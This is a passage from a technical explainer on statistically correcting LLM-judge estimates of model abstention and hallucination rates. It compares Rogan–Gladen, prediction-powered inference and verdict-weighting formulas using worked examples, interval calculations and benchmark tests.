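For the model that mostly abstains, about two-thirds of the apparent hallucinations would be abstentions that the judge missed. For the other model, misses and false positives would nearly cancel out. This judge's threshold, where the two errors cancel, is an abstention rate of about 29%, so the judged hallucination rate is an upper bound for the first model and very slightly too low for the second. The judged hallucination rates differ by a factor of 10, and the true rates by a factor of almost 30.

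PhantomBench's published hallucination rates could be too high or too low, because Jung and Gonen report neither their judge's recall nor its false-positive rate. Under the judge's prompt, a reply is a non-abstention if it describes the invented term as real "without sufficient caveats or uncertainty". A judge could therefore count a made-up definition with enough caveats as an abstention. If the judge did this more often than it missed real abstentions, the published rates would be too low.

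Even a valid upper bound on this rate doesn't limit how many replies contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found invented or incorrect claims about related topics in 11 of them (17.2%). For example, Qwen 3 8B replied that there was no well-documented event called the "Delta Air train crash", then described a supposed 2017 train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had grounded a Delta plane. If 17.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's abstentions also contained false claims, about 23% of its replies would include hallucinated content, compared with its reported hallucination rate of 7.3%. The 64 replies came from several models and are too few to give a reliable figure for any one of them.

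## How can human labels correct a judged rate?

A lower bound doesn't show how far above it the true abstention rate is. If people have labelled a few hundred of the replies, researchers can estimate the true rate and put a confidence interval around it. Three formulas do this, and each assumes that a different feature of the judge's mistakes is the same in the labelled sample as in the whole study. The wrong formula can produce an estimate of 0.8% from counts that indicate a rate of 18%.

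### Three formulas

The oldest formula comes from medicine. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen worked out how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from a screening test that makes mistakes. Their formula rearranges the earlier equation for the judged rate, where *s* is the judge's recall and *f* its false-positive rate:

true rate = (judged rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a judged rate of 24.5% is corrected to 0.225 ÷ 0.75, or 30%. The formula assumes that the judge has the same recall and false-positive rate on the labelled replies as on the rest of the study. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* because the labelled replies don't have to contain the same share of abstentions as the rest.

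Weighting by verdict uses precision instead, together with the share of abstentions among the replies that the judge left unmarked:

true rate = judged rate × precision + (1 − judged rate) × share of abstentions among unmarked replies

For the same judge, 94.3% of marked replies and 9.1% of unmarked ones are abstentions, so the estimate is 0.245 × 0.943 + 0.755 × 0.091, which is again 30%. This formula assumes that both percentages hold for the whole study.

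Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023 as a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. For abstention, with each label coded as 1 (abstention) or 0 (answer), it works like this:

true rate = judge's average over all replies + average of (human label − judge's label) over the labelled sample

In an invented example, a judge marks 24% of 10,000 replies as abstentions, and people label a random 200 of those 10,000. They find that the judge missed 14 abstentions and wrongly marked 4 answers as abstentions. Each miss counts as +1, each false positive as −1, and the other 182 replies as 0. The average difference is therefore 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 29%. The formula assumes that the average difference between human and judge labels is the same in the sample as in the whole study. Drawing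 the sample at random from the study's own replies ensures this, apart from chance variation.

### How wide are the intervals?

The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of its variance. For prediction-powered inference, the variance has one part for the judged replies and one for the labelled sample:

variance = judged rate × (1 − judged rate) / *n* + *d*² / *m*

In this formula, *n* is the number of judged replies, *m* is the number of human labels and *d* is the standard deviation of the differences between human and judge. In the example, *d*² is 18/200 − 0.05², or 0.0875. The variance is therefore 0.000018 + 0.000438, and the interval is 29% plus or minus about 4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give plus or minus about 6 points. Matching the precision of the corrected estimate without the judge would take about 450 human labels, about 250 more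 than were used.

The other two corrections have their own variances. In the formulas below, *j* is the judged rate, π is the estimated true rate, *P* is the precision and *u* is the share of abstentions among unmarked replies. The labelled sample contains *m*₁ abstentions and *m*₀ other replies. The judge marked *k*₁ of those replies and left *k*₀ unmarked.

| Method | Variance | Result in the example |
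|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | π(1 − π)/*m* | 29% ± 6.3 |
| Rogan–Gladen | [*j*(1 − *j*)/*n* + (1 − π)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + π²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* − *f*)² | 29% ± 5.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | *j*(1 − *j*)/*n* + *d*²/*m* | 29% ± 4.2 |
| Weighting by verdict | (*P* − *u*)²*j*(1 − *j*)/*n* + *j*²*P*(1 − *P*)/*k*₁ + (1 − *j*)²*u*(1 − *u*)/*k*₀ | 29% ± 4.0 |

The estimates are identical because the judge marked 24% of the labelled sample (48 of 200), the same share as in the full study. The intervals differ because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by *s* − *f*, which magnifies any error in the numerator. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that with large random samples and an imperfect judge, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. For yes-or-no labels, the best estimator they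 derive amounts to weighting by verdict. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, achieves the same precision by scaling the judge's contribution up or down. If the judge is useless, PPI++ reduces that contribution to nearly zero and relies on the human labels.

### The sample decides which formula applies

The audit by Li and colleagues shows how much the formulas' results can differ when the sample doesn't match the study. Its detector over-counted abstentions, with 13 false positives and 3 misses among 100 replies. Suppose researchers used these counts without adjustment to correct a study with a judged rate of 20%.

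| Correction | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | (0.20 − 0.194) / (0.909 − 0.194) | 0.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.20 + (3 − 13)/100 | 10% |
| Weighting by verdict | 0.20 × 0.698 + 0.80 × 0.053 | 18% |

All three formulas would give 33% at a judged rate of 43%, the rate in the audit itself, but they diverge at 20%. With a false-positive rate of 19.4%, even a model that never abstained would have a judged rate of 19.4%, so the Rogan–Gladen formula attributes nearly all of the 20% to false positives. Weighting by verdict counts 70% of the marked replies and 5% of the unmarked ones as true abstentions.

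If the researchers deliberately picked more marked replies than a random sample would contain, weighting by verdict is correct, because this choice doesn't change how often each verdict is right. Recall and the false-positive rate from such a sample need reweighting before they go into the Rogan–Gladen formula. For example, if 2,000 of 10,000 replies are marked and the sample contains 43 marked and 57 unmarked replies, each marked reply in the sample represents about 46.5 replies and each unmarked one about 140.

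| | Raw counts | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| True abstentions marked | 30 | 1,395 |
| Answers wrongly marked | 13 | 605 |
| Abstentions missed | 3 | 421 |
| Answers left unmarked | 54 | 7,579 |
| Recall | 91% | 77% |
| False-positive rate | 19% | 7.4% |

With the reweighted figures, the Rogan–Gladen formula also gives 18%.

Rogan–Gladen is instead the most accurate of the three methods when the labelled replies are a random sample from a different model that abstains more often, provided the judge's error rates are the same for both models. Suppose the judge has 77% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on both. Researchers label replies from a model that abstains 30% of the time, then use the results to correct the judged rate for a model that abstains 5% of the time. The judged rate for the second model is 5.75%, which Rogan–Gladen correctly adjusts to 5%. Prediction-powered inference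 gives 11%, because it adds the 5.5-point gap between the first model's true and judged rates. Weighting by verdict gives 14%, because it counts 9.1% of the unmarked replies as abstentions, the share for the first model.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of judges that grade correctness. They kept the true accuracy in the study at 50% and varied it in the labelled sample from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased. But the simulation fixed the judge's error rates in advance, so it doesn't test whether real judges keep the same error rates when the replies change.

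### A sample stratified twice

Reweighting the real audit by verdict alone isn't enough, because Li and colleagues also stratified the sample by whether the question deserved an abstention. The table compares the audit's four groups with the results of one of their 14-billion-parameter models on the full benchmark, reconstructed from the model's published abstention rate, precision and recall.

| Question | Detector's verdict | Share of audit | Share of full benchmark |
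|---|---|---|---|
| Deserves abstention | Abstention | 24% | 21% |
| Answerable | Abstention | 19% | 1.6% |
| Deserves abstention | Answer | 26% | 26% |
| Answerable | Answer | 31% | 52% |

A correct estimate would weight each group by its share of the benchmark, so an audited reply from the last group should count about 19 times as much as one from the second. But the paper gives the annotators' verdicts only for all marked and all unmarked replies, not by type of question. Depending on which groups the 13 false positives and 3 misses came from, the model's judged rate of 22.7% could be corrected to anywhere from 14% to 27%. If all the false positives came from the language-model judge rather than the phrase search, as the error analysis suggests, the range narrows to 14–20%. Publishing the human labels for each of the four groups would have allowed a single estimate.

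### Tests on human votes

Both sets of researchers tested their corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and choose the better one. Preferences are harder for models to judge than abstention, but every item in these tests has a human label.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often each of six models beat its opponents. In each of 100 trials, they measured the judge's errors on a random 10% of the human votes, corrected its estimate, and compared the result with the other 90% of the votes. The Rogan–Gladen correction reduced the bias for all six models, and its 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95–99% of trials. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, so many would be too wide to distinguish models of similar strength.

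Chen and colleagues compared several corrections on three pairs of models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes to measure errors, which was only 41 to 49 votes per pair. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, the intervals around the uncorrected rate never contained the true rate in 1,000 random splits. The corrected 90% intervals varied greatly in width.

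| Correction | Average width of 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ or their efficient estimator | 27–30 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 35–44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points |

The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the standard formula, so the judges seem to have added no precision here, even with the best correction. Their recall minus their false-positive rate was only 0.14 to 0.46. GPT-4o's difference in the AbstentionBench comparison was about 0.75, so a correction for abstention could be much more useful.

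Lee and colleagues also worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than the same number of human labels used alone. Suppose a judge labels a share *q* of abstentions correctly and the same share of other replies, and the judge can read an unlimited number of replies. The correction is then more precise if:

*q*(1 − *q*) / (2*q* − 1)² < π(1 − π)

At a true rate of 30%, *q* must be above about 87%. At 5%, it must be above about 96%, because human labels alone already give a fairly narrow interval when abstentions are rare. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another preference benchmark.

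Choosing the mix of labelled replies can also narrow the Rogan–Gladen interval. For a judge with 77% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, their rule divides 200 labels into about 105 abstentions and 95 other replies. If the true rate is 30% and the study has 10,000 replies, this mix narrows the interval to plus or minus 4.3 points, from 4.9 with a random sample. But people would have to read about 350 random replies to find 105 abstentions, so the method saves work only if a labelled collection already exists. Looking only among replies that the judge marked as abstentions would be quicker but would make recall look too high.

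The same correction extends to judges that distinguish full, partial and no abstention, but it then requires the probability of each verdict for each true label. In a simulation with six grades for academic papers, the judge gave middle grades too often, assigning "weak accept" to about 312 of 1,000 papers when the true number was 250. With 200 human labels, the correction reduced the estimate to about 265. A judge that labels too many replies as partial abstentions would need the same kind of correction, and the human sample would have to include enough examples of each of the three labels.

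### When the model or the judge changes

If researchers replace the judge, they can keep the human labels. They only need to run the new judge on the labelled replies and calculate new error rates, as Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The same applies if they change the judge's prompt but not the labelling rule. If they used those labels to improve the new prompt, they need fresh labels to measure its errors.

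Prediction-powered inference needs human labels for each tested model's own replies, so 200 labels for each of the 17 models in AgentAbstain would total 3,400. Rogan–Gladen needs no new labels for an additional model if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every model, but hedging makes this unlikely for abstention. In the earlier example, the judge's recall was 95% for the blunt model and 60% for the hedging model. Applying the 95% to both would correct the hedging model's judged rate from 24% to only 25%, although its true rate is 40%. The blunt model's rate would be correctly estimated at 30%, so the hedging model would wrongly appear to abstain less often than the blunt one.

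Fiedler tested this problem on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges graded replies from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen on biology. The table shows each method's estimate of Gemma's lead when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
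| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured as recall minus the false-positive rate, was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by 0.09 would turn a 1-point error into about 11 points. PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

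On mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. The difference in the judge's ability between the models was small enough to be due to chance. Correcting both models with shared error rates nevertheless put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats similar judge ability on both models as necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates, and recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model with confidence intervals. Checking this requires human labels for every model's answers, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

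### When abstentions are rare

Corrections are also unreliable when the judged rate is close to the false-positive rate. In the invented sample of 200, the judge wrongly marked 4 of 142 answers, or 2.8%, but the true false-positive rate could be from about 1% to 7%. If a study using this judge has a judged rate of 3%, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected rate of 0.3% using the observed false-positive rate, 2.7% using 1%, and a negative value using 7%. Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at 0% and 100%, which removes impossible values but doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

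Prediction-powered inference can understate uncertainty when the labelled sample contains no mistakes. If people and the judge agree on all 200 labelled replies, *d* is zero and the standard formula assigns no uncertainty to the correction. Yet the judge could still be missing abstentions in up to about 1.5% of all replies, so a judged rate of 3% could mean a true rate of about 4.5%. Lee and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their interval by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each set of counts used to estimate recall and the false-positive rate.

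### Labelling the doubtful replies more often

Researchers might want to label a larger share of the replies that divide a judge panel than of the unanimous ones. This doesn't bias the correction if they fix each group's chance of selection in advance and weight each labelled reply by the inverse of that chance. Suppose a panel splits on 1,000 of 10,000 replies, and people label 100 of the split replies and 100 of the 9,000 unanimous ones. They find 20 misses and 5 false positives among the split replies, a net of 15 misses, and 2 misses and 1 false positive among the unanimous ones, a net of 1. Each labelled split reply represents 10 replies and each labelled unanimous one represents 90, so the correction is (15 × 10 + 1 × 90) ÷ 10,000, or 2.4 percentage points. Without weights, it would be (15 + 1) ÷ 200, or 8 points.

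The interval around this correction is about 3 points either way, no narrower than labels on 200 randomly chosen replies would give at the same error rates. Most of the uncertainty comes from the few mistakes among replies on which the panel was unanimous, because each of those mistakes represents 90 replies.

Problems arise if researchers use the results so far to decide what to label next, for example by concentrating on a type of reply where they have just found several misses. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier labels. Some newer methods relax this assumption. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, a software library that estimates averages and supports stratified and actively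 chosen samples. These methods still need a record of how the researchers chose each reply, which they can't reconstruct from the four-cell table alone.
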